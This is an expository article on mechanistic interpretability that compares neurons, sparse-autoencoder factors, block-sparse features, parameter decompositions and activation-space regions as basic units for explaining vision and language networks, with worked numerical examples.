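An autoencoder trained on millions of activations has far fewer factors than inputs, so it can't give each input its own factor and has to learn patterns that recur. But because it is also trained to use few factors per input, it can still give a common combination, such as fur with metal, its own factor.

### The missing curve detectors

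The first five layers of InceptionV1 were a good place to try sparse autoencoders, since researchers had already catalogued them neuron by neuron. For *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on a total of 5 billion activations. She sampled ten positions in each ImageNet photograph, favouring positions with high activations over empty backgrounds. For each factor, she looked at photographs from ten ranges of activation, which guards against labels that fit only the strongest responses.

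The catalogue of curve detectors in mixed3b had no neuron for some orientations. Gorton tested the factors on artificial curves of many orientations and sizes. Some factors closely matched the known neurons, while others responded to curves at the missing orientations. A list of neurons omits these additional curve detectors because the network represents each one only as a combination of neurons.

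Other factors separated responses that a single neuron had mixed. Neuron 3b:376 responds to boundaries, and more strongly to those with fur on one side. The autoencoder produced one factor for boundaries in general and another for boundaries with fur. Neuron 44 of conv2d1, which earlier researchers couldn't categorise, contributed to factors for brightness gradients in several directions, for colour contrast and for more complex stripe-like patterns.

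Neuron 3b:359 responds to curves in two very different orientations. It contributed mainly to three factors, one for each curve and one that responded to both. Gorton suspected that the double-curve factor was a failure of the autoencoder, so she trained two more autoencoders with a larger penalty weight λ. As λ rose, the strongest activation of the double-curve factor fell and those of the single-curve factors rose. This fits her suspicion, but it mainly shows which description has the lower loss under a heavier penalty. The neuron's share in the double-curve factor depended on λ, even though the network itself did not change.

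The factors also depend on which neurons the autoencoder is trained on. To save computation, Gorton had trained on only the branch of mixed3b with 5×5 filters, expecting most features to stay within a branch. When she later trained on the whole layer, no factor lay entirely within that branch. Curve detectors were among the factors most concentrated there, but even the most concentrated factor had only about 80% of its positive weight in the branch. She notes that an autoencoder trained on one branch will miss features that span several. Training on one branch can therefore give an incomplete list of a neuron's roles.

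Gorton describes these results as examples and doesn't claim to have tested them systematically. The missing detectors are her best-supported finding, because synthetic curves let anyone measure which orientation a factor responds to without deciding what a set of photographs has in common. A useful control would be to train an autoencoder on a copy of InceptionV1 with random weights. Finding curve factors in that copy would weaken the case that training created the ones in the trained network, since photographs contain many edges and curves and even an untrained network passes some of that structure on.

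### Features that need more than one direction

The missing detectors might also mean that individual curve detectors are the wrong thing to count. Orientation is continuous, so a network could represent it as a position on a circle, such as (cos θ, sin θ) for a curve at angle θ. A sparse autoencoder would have to cover this circle with separate directions. If it has eight factors, 45° apart, and uses only one per curve, a curve halfway between two of them leaves an error of 38% of its length (sin 22.5°). With sixteen factors, the largest error is 20%. A larger autoencoder can therefore reduce its error by learning more and narrower curve detectors, regardless of how many the network has.

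Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, therefore replace single directions with small blocks of directions. They write the activations as

x ≈ z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + …

where D is now a block of b directions and z is a list of b numbers instead of one. Only a few blocks are active for each input. The length of z shows how strongly the feature is present, and its direction shows which version of the feature it is, such as a curve's orientation. With b = 1, this is a sparse autoencoder. The method selects or drops a block as a whole. Otherwise, as *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) explains, it would fall apart into separate one-dimensional features again.

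On InceptionV1, a single block stayed active for curves of every orientation. Fel and colleagues, including Cammarata, conclude that the curve neurons and Gorton's factors are both slices of one continuous feature, and they call the separate factors an artefact of the method. On this account, no curve detectors were missing, because the neurons covered the full range of orientations unevenly and the autoencoder divided it more finely.

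They gave this block 16 dimensions, far more than a circle needs, and measured how its output changed as an artificial curve turned. Three waves accounted for 89% of the variation. One repeats after a full turn (59%), one after half a turn (18%) and one after a third of a turn (12%). A neuron that uses only the half-turn wave responds equally to a curve and to the same curve upside down. Fel and colleagues use this to explain families of curve neurons that don't distinguish the two. If the preferred curves of 3b:359 are half a turn apart, it may be one of these neurons, and its double response would then reflect one feature instead of a mixture of two. A sum of enough waves can describe any repeating pattern, so the finding is informative only because the block needed so few, which Fel and colleagues report was far from what they would expect by chance.

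In each block, b numbers describe a neuron's role. These numbers depend on an arbitrary choice of axes, since we can rotate the directions in D and rotate z to compensate. The length of the vector they form doesn't change, so we can still measure how much the neuron takes part in a feature. But "this neuron detects curves at 30°" now describes where on the circle the neuron responds most, rather than a separate feature.

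The evidence for blocks in larger models comes from DINOv3, a vision transformer trained without labels. Fel and colleagues compared methods by the number of bits needed to describe an activation to a fixed accuracy, and blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions. Part of the saving comes from having to specify fewer active items. Choosing 10 active blocks out of 1,000 takes about 78 bits. If each block were split into three independent factors, choosing 30 out of 3,000 would take about 239 bits. When Fel and colleagues allowed blocks of up to 16 dimensions, the average block used only about three.

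Some of the DINOv3 blocks correspond to measurable properties. Fel and colleagues rendered twelve 3D models while moving an artificial sun. One block followed the amount of sunlight on the object and another followed the amount of cast shadow, whether the object was a rabbit, a cow or a teapot. Because the same blocks worked for every object, there is good evidence that they track lighting rather than the objects themselves. Finding some blocks that varied with the lighting isn't surprising, since the researchers searched for them.

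### Do two runs find the same factors?

If a neuron's roles are real, training the same kind of autoencoder twice on the same activations should produce the same list of roles, but often it doesn't. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) describes it as a big problem that autoencoders identical except for their random starting weights can learn significantly different factors.

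Changing the number of factors also changes which factors are found. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues (2025) found that, in language models, larger autoencoders contain some factors that smaller ones miss. They also trained a second autoencoder on the factors of the first, which split a factor for Einstein into parts for scientists, Germany and famous people. So there may be no autoencoder size that gives a complete list of factors that can't be divided further. For an image network, the same question would be whether "terrier" is one factor or a sum of "dog", "small" and "wiry fur".

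One proposed remedy is the archetypal autoencoder, a 2025 design that requires each factor to be a weighted average of real activations. This makes the factors more stable from run to run, but stable factors can still be wrong, as the cats on cars show. With only those two photographs, the only averages that fit both exactly are the photographs' own activations, (2, 5, 3) and (1, 2, 1). Every run would find these factors and give each neuron two roles. The fur factor (1, 1, 0) isn't available because neither photograph shows fur alone. If we add the cat on the lawn and the empty car, the same constraint leads to the fur and metal factors. The quality of the stable factors therefore depends on whether the data show the features separately.

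In artificial tests, blocks are more stable than single factors, though not completely stable. Jerpelea and Ananthram generated data from 128 known features, half of them straight lines and half curved shapes such as circles and helices, with four features in each example. On average, the best-matching unit recovered 77% of a feature's variation for blocks and 36% for a sparse autoencoder with the same number of parameters. Fel and colleagues had reported 93% to 97% for blocks and about 53% for a sparse autoencoder on similar data. Both tests favour blocks because the data consist of low-dimensional shapes by design.

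Jerpelea and Ananthram then trained ten versions with different random starts. Every feature had its own block in at least one run, but in other runs some were split between two blocks or not recovered even with eight. Giving the method exactly 128 blocks didn't fix this. Two blocks would begin to represent the same feature early in training, then specialise in different parts of it. Once each covered what the other missed, there was no training pressure to remove either. A new rule that makes overlapping blocks compete raised the share of curved features that were recovered well from 77% to 90%.

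The opposite error also occurred. Because every block had three dimensions, one block sometimes held up to three unrelated straight-line features. Such a block is polysemantic in much the same way as a neuron, so replacing neurons with blocks doesn't guarantee that each unit has one meaning.

On real image models, Jerpelea and Ananthram trained one set of blocks on DINO, one on CLIP and one on both models together, and matched blocks across the sets by when they were active. The joint set contained counterparts for 82% of the DINO blocks but only 53% of the CLIP blocks. Training on two models at once is a bigger change than a new random start, so ordinary repeat runs would probably agree better than these percentages suggest. The researchers also found that most of the features they tested were spread over several blocks, and they had to remove many blocks at once to see an effect.

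### What the factors leave out

Every sparse decomposition also leaves an error, x − x̂, which contains some of a neuron's activity. If a neuron's activation is 5 and the factors account for 4, its listed roles don't explain the remaining 1. Bağcı and colleagues' tests showed that this error can lower the network's accuracy.

Fel and colleagues reply that a decomposition needs to be only as accurate as the task requires. They rounded DINOv3's activations more and more coarsely and measured when performance fell. Classification and segmentation (labelling each part of an image) were almost unaffected until the activations had lost about 20% of their variation. Depth estimation needed about 90% of the variation to keep 95% of its accuracy.

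These thresholds are useful, but an autoencoder's errors may do more harm than rounding errors of the same size. Rounding disturbs every feature a little, whereas an autoencoder may reproduce common features well and omit rare ones entirely. The average error can then look small even though one neuron has lost its only role in recognising, say, a snorkel. Current decompositions also don't always reach the thresholds. Jerpelea and Ananthram's joint blocks captured 71% of the variation in DINO and 66% in CLIP, although the threshold may differ between models and layers.

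### Dividing the weights instead of the activations

Activations show which neurons are active together, but two neurons can be active together without contributing to the same computation. Parameter decomposition therefore divides the network's weights. It treats all the weights as one long list, θ, and writes it as a sum of components, each with a share of the weights:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + …

A neuron with a weight of 0.8 on fur and 0.9 on metal could have the weights (0.8, 0) in one component and (0, 0.9) in another. If a photograph shows a cat and no metal, we can remove the metal component without changing the neuron's activation. The weights could also be split into (0.4, 0) and (0.4, 0.9), which have the same sum, but then the network would need both components for every photograph of a cat. The method searches for the split that needs the fewest components for each input.

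Braun and colleagues turned this into three training goals:

- The components must add up to the original weights, which the method enforces by minimising the mean squared difference.
- For each input, the few components with the highest attributions must produce nearly the same output as the whole network.
- Each component must be simple, meaning that it involves few directions and few layers.

They tested this on small networks whose computations they knew. On Elhage and colleagues' network with five features and two hidden dimensions, the method found five components, one for each feature. The components pointed in almost exactly the true directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, but were about 11% too short. Training on this network was fragile and needed a special adjustment. In a network with 40 features and 10 dimensions, the similarity was 0.996.

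In another experiment, more directly relevant to multi-role neurons, a network with 50 neurons had to compute x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs, making 100 functions in all. The trained network shared neurons among functions, which worked better than giving 50 functions a neuron each and ignoring the rest. Braun and colleagues measured a neuron's contribution to a function by multiplying how strongly the function's input affects the neuron by how strongly the neuron affects the function's output. The decomposition found a component for each function, and each component used largely the same neurons as its function did in the original network. One neuron's weights could therefore appear in several components, each showing what the neuron contributed to one function.

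To check this, the researchers removed half of the components at random. The error rose only a little if the component for the active input remained, but a lot if it was removed. Some components also carried part of a second function, so removing them sometimes caused unexpected errors. This happened more often when the 50 neurons were divided between two layers. Even with known functions and a small network, the method didn't always give each component a single function.

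In these toy tasks, which the researchers built out of separate functions, a neuron's roles can be listed exactly. The results don't show that the same is true in an image classifier, where the computations that recognise a terrier and a spaniel may overlap gradually, with no natural place to divide them.

### How far has parameter decomposition scaled?

Braun and colleagues' method was too computationally demanding for ordinary networks, partly because each component was as large as the network itself. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) has the same aims but uses smaller components, each of which reads one direction in a layer's input and writes one direction in its output. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), the stochastic method also learns to predict which components matter for an input instead of always selecting a fixed number.

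By April 2026, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues had decomposed an entire small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters (*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, 2026). InceptionV1 has fewer parameters but many more layers, and its convolutional filters may pose additional problems.

Bushnaq and colleagues mainly changed the test of which pieces an input doesn't need, making it harder to pass. Suppose two pieces add 5 and −5 to the same value. Removing both changes nothing, so they seem unnecessary, but removing only one changes the value by 5. The 2025 method removes random combinations of supposedly unnecessary pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues instead search for the combination whose removal does the most damage and train the decomposition to withstand its removal. They report that the resulting pieces are about as interpretable as the factors of comparable activation-based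 methods, and that their method is less likely to split one feature into several narrower ones.

In the attention layers, the pieces often spanned several attention heads. Heads, like neurons, are units defined by the architecture, so this is the same situation as several neurons sharing one factor. Bushnaq and colleagues also used their understanding of the pieces to edit the weights by hand and predictably change one behaviour of the model, which is stronger evidence than a plausible label.

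A weight matrix, like a set of activations, can generally be decomposed in many ways. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, stress that the weights alone don't show which decomposition corresponds to what the model does. They therefore tie each piece of the weights to a factor of the activations, so that the piece is active only when that factor is. They also train the pieces to reproduce their layer's output, instead of judging them mainly by the model's final output. This makes training easier in deep models.

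They tried it on one table of weights in each of three language models, the largest of which was Qwen-3-8B, with about 8 billion parameters. On Gemma-2-2B, an AI judge had to pick the odd one out of five passages, much as in Bağcı and colleagues' test. It was right 62% of the time for Cao and colleagues' pieces and 20% of the time, the same as guessing, for pieces from Bushnaq and colleagues' method. This comparison comes from the developers of the competing method and covers only one table of weights, but it suggests that success on a four-layer model doesn't necessarily carry over to larger ones. Tying weights to activations also means that instability in the activation factors could affect the weight components.

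None of these tests involved an image classifier. A natural next step would be to decompose the car circuit in InceptionV1, because Olah and colleagues disagree with Cammarata about what the circuit's dog neurons do with the car feature. If the dog neurons carry the car feature for later use, a decomposition should produce a car component that includes part of their weights, and removing this component should affect how well the network recognizes cars but not dogs. If Cammarata is right that no later neuron recovers the feature, removing such a component should have little effect on either.

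Dan Balsam, chief technology officer of Goodfire, where several of these methods originated, doesn't expect any one of them to replace the others. As The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* summarises his view, interpretability techniques are competing proposals for how to factor a model. He expects something like blocks to suit a transformer's running total and parameter decomposition to suit attention, but thinks the layers of neurons are already fairly sparse and tractable.

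Braun and colleagues accept that a neuron-by-neuron description of a network captures its behaviour with perfect accuracy, but they object that it is longer than necessary and uses polysemantic parts. A decomposition into factors introduces errors and depends on the settings used, so it is worthwhile only if it is shorter or easier to understand than the list of neurons it replaces.

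## Are neurons the right basic units of explanation?

Whether researchers should replace neurons with factors depends on what they need from a basic unit of explanation. An ideal unit would have five properties:

- **Readable description:** a person can state in a few words what activates the unit.
- **Matching effect:** changing the unit changes the network's behaviour as the description predicts.
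- **Completeness:** the units together reproduce what the network does.
- **Short total description:** listing the units and how much of each an image contains takes less space than listing the raw numbers.
- **Stability:** different researchers, images and settings lead to the same units.

A label can be easy to understand but predict a neuron's responses poorly. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that image models rely on texture more than people do, for instance by recognising an elephant from its hide instead of its shape. "Elephant" would be a readable label for a neuron that responds to wrinkled grey skin, but it would wrongly predict a response to a smooth toy elephant.

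A sparser description can also be longer overall. Suppose a layer has 500 neurons and we describe its activations for 1,000 photographs. If every photograph has its own factor, only one factor applies to each, but the factors alone take 1,000×500 = 500,000 numbers. With 50 shared factors and five per photograph, the factors take 25,000 numbers, and another 10,000 specify which factors apply to each photograph and how strongly. The first description is sparser but about 14 times as long. Sharkey and colleagues therefore suggest that description length may be a better target than sparsity.

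### Rotating the axes

An early paper, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), compared the handwritten digits that most activated single neurons with those that scored highest along random directions in the same layer. The digits for random directions looked just as coherent. One random direction, for example, picked out digits with a loop at the lower left. If this were true in general, labelling neurons would be no better than labelling random mixtures of neurons.

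Bau and colleagues tested this with their Network Dissection scores. They randomly rotated the axes of the last convolutional layer, which has 256 neurons, in an AlexNet trained to recognise 205 kinds of place. Each new axis was a mixture of neurons. They then counted how many different concepts had a detector. The rotated axes had detectors for 80% fewer concepts than the neurons did. Smaller rotations removed fewer detectors.

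The rotation doesn't affect accuracy, because later weights can undo it. Suppose a layer has one neuron for cats and one for cars, with activations (4, 0) for a cat and (0, 4) for a car. Rotating the axes by 45° turns these into (2.83, −2.83) and (2.83, 2.83), so the value on the first axis is now the same for both. A later neuron that used the weights (1, 0) to detect cats can use (0.71, −0.71) instead and still get 4 for the cat and 0 for the car.

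In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) also tested whether a network can learn from rotated activations. They kept the lower layers of an AlexNet fixed and retrained the upper layers from scratch, with and without a rotation. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.7% with the rotation and to 51.9% without it. The network can therefore classify almost equally well with far fewer readable units, so good performance doesn't explain why its neurons are readable.

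The 2013 result may have come from looking only at top images, the ones that produce the strongest activations. Zhou and colleagues found a rotated axis whose top images consistently showed heads, but which matched heads less well over the whole dataset. Handwritten digits also share a few simple strokes, so it is easy to find something in common among any group of them.

The rotation experiment shows that neurons are much easier to interpret than random directions, but the directions a sparse autoencoder searches for may be easier still. The result also depends on the network's design. Batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's activations during training, significantly reduced the number of detectors. Zhou and colleagues suspect that it lets training rotate the axes more easily.

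The number of concepts that a layer's neurons detect can also depend on the layer's width. In a modified AlexNet, tripling the last convolutional layer to 768 neurons produced detectors for many more concepts with almost no change in accuracy, while widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 neurons added few. The original layer may have had too few neurons for its features, or the wider network may have learned new features.

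### Why the neurons' axes are special

The usual explanation is that the activation function acts on each neuron separately. This is hard to test in an ordinary network, because the directions the activation function acts along are the neurons themselves. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, separated the two by designing activation functions that act along other directions. One test network, a small autoencoder that compressed and reconstructed handwritten digits, had 24 neurons in its middle layer and an activation function that acted along 48 chosen directions.

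For each pair of chosen directions, Bird rotated a cone through the plane containing them and counted how many of the layer's activation patterns fell inside it. The cone extended about 26° on each side of its axis. After training, the count rose whenever the cone passed certain chosen directions, whereas before training it stayed low throughout. The activations didn't line up with the neurons when the activation function acted along directions other than the neurons' own, which is good evidence that the activation function causes the alignment.

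Activations along a single neuron's axis don't necessarily share a meaning, since both cats and cars could produce them. Bird found some neurons that were each dedicated to one human-chosen group of images, but the networks were small and trained on digits or tiny photographs.

*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) reports that neurons tended to be less interpretable the more closely their activity tracked the average activity of the others. One possible explanation is that a neuron that is often active alone represents its feature by itself.

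Some vectors in a network have no activation function acting on each entry. Elhage and colleagues give the example of word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in language models. Researchers look for meaningful directions in these embeddings instead of interpreting single entries. Another example is a vision transformer's residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

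### Small circuits of neurons in language models

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared neurons directly with the factors of sparse autoencoders. They studied how the language model Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. For example, it should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents". Let m be the model's score for the correct verb minus its score for the wrong one.

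For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs of sentences to rank the units by attribution. They kept the highest-ranked units as the circuit and tested it on 40 new pairs, using two measures:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m with everything − m with nothing)

completeness = (m without the circuit − m with nothing) / (m with everything − m with nothing)

"With nothing" means that every unit under study is set to its average activation. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0, because nothing outside the circuit should be able to do the task. If m is 4 for the whole model, 0 with nothing, 3.8 with only the circuit and 0.2 without the circuit, then faithfulness is 0.95 and completeness is 0.05.

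About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect values on both measures, which made neurons about as sparse as the factors. Earlier studies had favoured factors partly because they measured neurons in the wrong place, after another set of weights in the transformer had mixed the neurons' activations to add them to the running total. Arora and colleagues found that circuits built from these mixed values were about 100 times as large as circuits built from the activations, as one would expect if the activation function makes the neurons' axes special.

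The result also depended on the attribution method. With an older method, circuits made of neurons had to be somewhat larger than circuits made of factors. A method that treats the model as linear around each input closed the gap.

Using neurons as the units of explanation requires no auxiliary model and leaves no reconstruction error. Such errors can be large. Sharkey and colleagues report that inserting a sparse autoencoder with 16 million factors into GPT-4 reduced its performance to that of a model trained with 10% of the computation.

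But a small circuit may still be hard to interpret. Arora and colleagues traced how a version of Llama answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which they sorted into six groups. Changing the activations of five of these groups changed the model's top answer in the way their descriptions suggested. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name capitals of other states. This is good evidence for those descriptions, but it leaves 234 neurons unexplained. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

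They tested only language models, so their results may not apply to image networks. They suggest that newer neuron layer designs make language models' activations sparser, and InceptionV1 doesn't use those designs.

The earlier ablation of VGG-16 allows a rough comparison. If we take chance accuracy (50%) as zero, the 20 neurons most important for ski resorts, out of 512 in the last convolutional layer, have a faithfulness of (77.7 − 50)/(81.4 − 50) = 0.88 and a completeness of (53.5 − 50)/(81.4 − 50) = 0.11. So 4% of the layer's neurons account for most of the network's ability to recognise ski resorts. This suggests that circuits of neurons can be small in image networks too, but not that they are as small as circuits of factors.

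### What a list of neurons leaves out

Accurate descriptions of every neuron can miss a simple pattern across neurons. Many of the 64 neurons in InceptionV1's first layer respond to stripes at different angles and widths. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) looked for the properties that vary across the whole group. They used independent component analysis, which rewrites activations as a sum of parts that are as statistically independent as possible, and made images to show how each part varies.

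With 16 components, the researchers recognised all seven properties they had expected: the frequency, angle and phase of the stripes, and four colour contrasts. Seven properties make a shorter description than 64 labels. However, they judged the images by eye while knowing what they hoped to find, which they warn could lead to confirmation bias.

The choice of method also mattered. Dey and colleagues made 28 artificial filters that varied in frequency, angle and phase. Independent component analysis recovered all three properties, principal component analysis recovered all but the angle, and non-negative matrix factorisation recovered none.

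Lists of neurons also make it hard to see how neurons work together. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which neuron A responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and neuron B responds to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. Suppose a later car neuron has a weight of 1 on each and a bias of −1.5. A wheel gives A and B an activation of 1 each, so the car neuron's activation is 0.5. If only one of them is active, the total is −0.5 and the ReLU outputs 0. The car neuron can therefore distinguish wheels even though neither A nor B can on its own. But a cat's ear next to a dog's nose would also activate it, an example of interference.

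The weights and bias make this calculation explicit, so a neuron-level description that includes them is complete, but its size is a problem. A layer of 832 neurons has 345,696 pairs, and some computations depend on more than two neurons at once. Nanda's worry about rare combinations applies here, because researchers could label every neuron correctly and still not know which combinations matter.

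### Doubts about directions

A direction can represent the wheel as an equal mixture of A and B. How much of a network we can explain this way depends on how many of its concepts are directions. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish a weak hypothesis, that networks represent some concepts as directions, from a strong one, that they represent all concepts this way. Many successful examples support the weak hypothesis, but they provide much less support for the strong one, because a method that searches only for directions won't find anything else. Sharkey and colleagues also cite studies that found the strong hypothesis false for some models.

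Even if a network represented everything as directions, some directions might not correspond to anything people recognise in an image. A direction could, for example, serve only to cancel interference between other features. It would affect the network, but researchers would struggle to label it however many photographs they examined.

A more basic objection is that a network can behave as if it knows something that it doesn't represent anywhere. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this tacit representation. For example, a chess program may prefer a strong move because it has searched thousands of continuations, without storing why the move is better.

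Convolutional networks have tacit knowledge too. InceptionV1 responds to a curve in much the same way wherever it appears in an image because it applies the same weights at every position. No neuron or direction represents the rule that position doesn't matter, so even a complete catalogue of the network's features would leave that rule out. Such a catalogue can therefore miss things that affect how the network behaves.

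### Regions of activation space

A direction's effect can also change with its strength. Black and colleagues increased all of a layer's activations for a photograph of a cougar by the same factor, which leaves their direction unchanged. The network then classified the photograph as a cheetah.

They therefore propose a different unit, a region of activation space in which the same neurons stay on and the same neurons stay off. To see how this works, let f be the amount of fur in an image and m the amount of metal. Two neurons use these inputs, and a later neuron adds their activations:

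N₁ = max(0, f + m − 2)

N₂ = max(0, m − f)

| N₁ | N₂ | Sum of the two | Effect of one more unit of fur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 0 | 0 |
| On | Off | f + m − 2 | +1 |
| Off | On | m − f | −1 |
| On | On | 2m − 2 | 0 |

Fur has a constant effect within each region, but that effect may disappear or reverse in another region. If f is 0.5 and m is 1, only N₂ is on and the sum is 0.5. Multiplying both inputs by four also turns on N₁, so the sum becomes 6 instead of 2.

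Mathematicians call such flat-sided regions polytopes, which gives the polytope lens its name. Two neurons can create up to four regions, and 20 can create about a million. Black and colleagues therefore group neighbouring regions. Regions that share a boundary differ in only one neuron and usually transform activations in similar ways.

"Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens" tests three predictions, the first being that a region of activation space can have a single meaning where a direction has several. The researchers sorted activations from InceptionV1's layer mixed4c into clusters, and most clusters had one meaning, such as a particular kind of animal. This is weak evidence for regions, because similar activations usually have similar meanings anyway. Directions found with non-negative matrix factorisation also mostly kept one meaning across regions. Unlike the original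 InceptionV1, the copy they used had batch normalisation, so its neurons may have been harder to interpret than usual.

The second prediction was that boundaries would be denser between images of different categories than between images of the same category. This was true of a trained InceptionV1 but not of an untrained one. The difference was small but grew in later layers.

Finally, they predicted that scaling up an activation pattern would change the network's answer where the pattern crossed many boundaries. Instead, the boundaries were densest between zero and the original pattern, while the network's answer often changed at larger scales, where there were few boundaries.

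Regions account exactly for the effects of the ReLU, but there are far too many to list, and a label that holds in one region may fail in another. Black and colleagues say they aren't sure that the benefits outweigh these drawbacks. They also don't know how to use regions to divide a network into features that people can understand separately.

### Mixed neurons in the brain

Neuroscientists have had a similar debate. For about a century, most accepted the neuron doctrine, the view that one understands a nervous system by learning what individual neurons respond to and what they do in larger circuits. Researchers using this approach discovered cells in the frog's retina that detect small moving patches and cells in the visual cortex that detect edges.

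More recently, neuroscientists have paid more attention to mixed selectivity, in which a neuron responds to several variables or combinations of them. Rigotti and colleagues argued in 2013 that mixed selectivity is important for complex tasks. It can let a later neuron make more distinctions by taking a weighted sum of its inputs.

For example, let a be 1 if a photograph contains a cat and b be 1 if it contains a car. Suppose a later neuron has to respond when exactly one of them is present. A weighted sum of a and b followed by a ReLU can't do this, because with no bias towards responding to an empty photograph, weights that detect a cat alone and a car alone produce an even higher total when both are present. Adding a mixed neuron, d = max(0, a + b − 0.5), solves the problem:

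| Photograph | a | b | d | 3a + 3b − 4d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat only | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Car only | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Cat and car | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

Like the neurons that help multiply two numbers, neuron d may look polysemantic, but the computation needs its mixture of cat and car, so separate cat and car neurons can't replace it.

This example weakens the case for judging a neuron by its preferred images. But it supports treating neurons as units of explanation, because the calculation works only if a single cut-off applies to the cat and car inputs together. The example does not show whether image networks often use mixed neurons in this way.

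### Does an explanation need one basic unit?

No candidate meets all five criteria. In the table below, "directions" means a set of as many new axes as there are neurons, and "factors" means the factors of a sparse autoencoder.

| Criterion | Neurons | Directions | Factors | Regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable description | Often, for strong activations | Rarely if random, more often if chosen well | Often | Often, for groups of regions |
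| Matching effect | Easy to test, with mixed results | Possible to test | Possible to test, but the reconstruction error complicates it | Exact within a region, but hard to put into words |
| Completeness | Exact | Exact | Approximate | Exact |
| Short total description | No | Depends on the directions | Often, if the task tolerates some error | No |
| Stability | Fixed after training, though labels may vary | Depends on the method | Depends on the method, images and starting weights | Fixed after training, though groups depend on settings |

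The best argument for neurons is that the network applies its activation function to them. Every researcher who runs the same image through the same network gets the same activations. Neurons also provide a common reference, since each factor of a layer is a list of neurons and their weights. A neuron may still not have a short or complete label.

Directions and factors can describe features that are spread over several neurons. Later neurons take weighted sums, so they can use a feature spread over ten neurons as easily as one with its own neuron. An explanation that treats those ten neurons separately may miss the feature, as the catalogue of InceptionV1's neurons missed some curve detectors. Regions are most useful for finding out when a description stops being valid. For example, whether a direction keeps its effect on unusual images depends on which neurons those images turn on or off.

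The best unit may therefore depend on the question. A single neuron is a sensible unit for explaining why removing one bed detector makes a network much worse at recognising youth hostels. A block of directions may describe how a network represents the angle of a curve more simply than a list of curve detectors. When researchers wanted to remove a cake from a caption, parts of neurons worked better than whole neurons.

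The best argument for insisting on one kind of unit is that a researcher who can try neurons, dozens of autoencoders and several ways of clustering will probably find some unit that supports a favoured theory. Explanations in different units are also hard to combine into an account of the whole network, which researchers would need to rule out an overlooked function.

Researchers can reduce the first problem by choosing the question and the kind of unit before they see the results. They can also compare each new kind of unit with neurons on the same task, as Arora and colleagues recommend for new methods of finding factors. In InceptionV1's car circuit, for example, they could count the neurons or factors per layer needed to reach a faithfulness of 0.9. They could then ask people to predict from the units' labels which photographs the network will misclassify when a unit is removed. If neurons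 gave the smaller circuit but factors led to better predictions, neurons might be better for editing the network and factors for explaining it.
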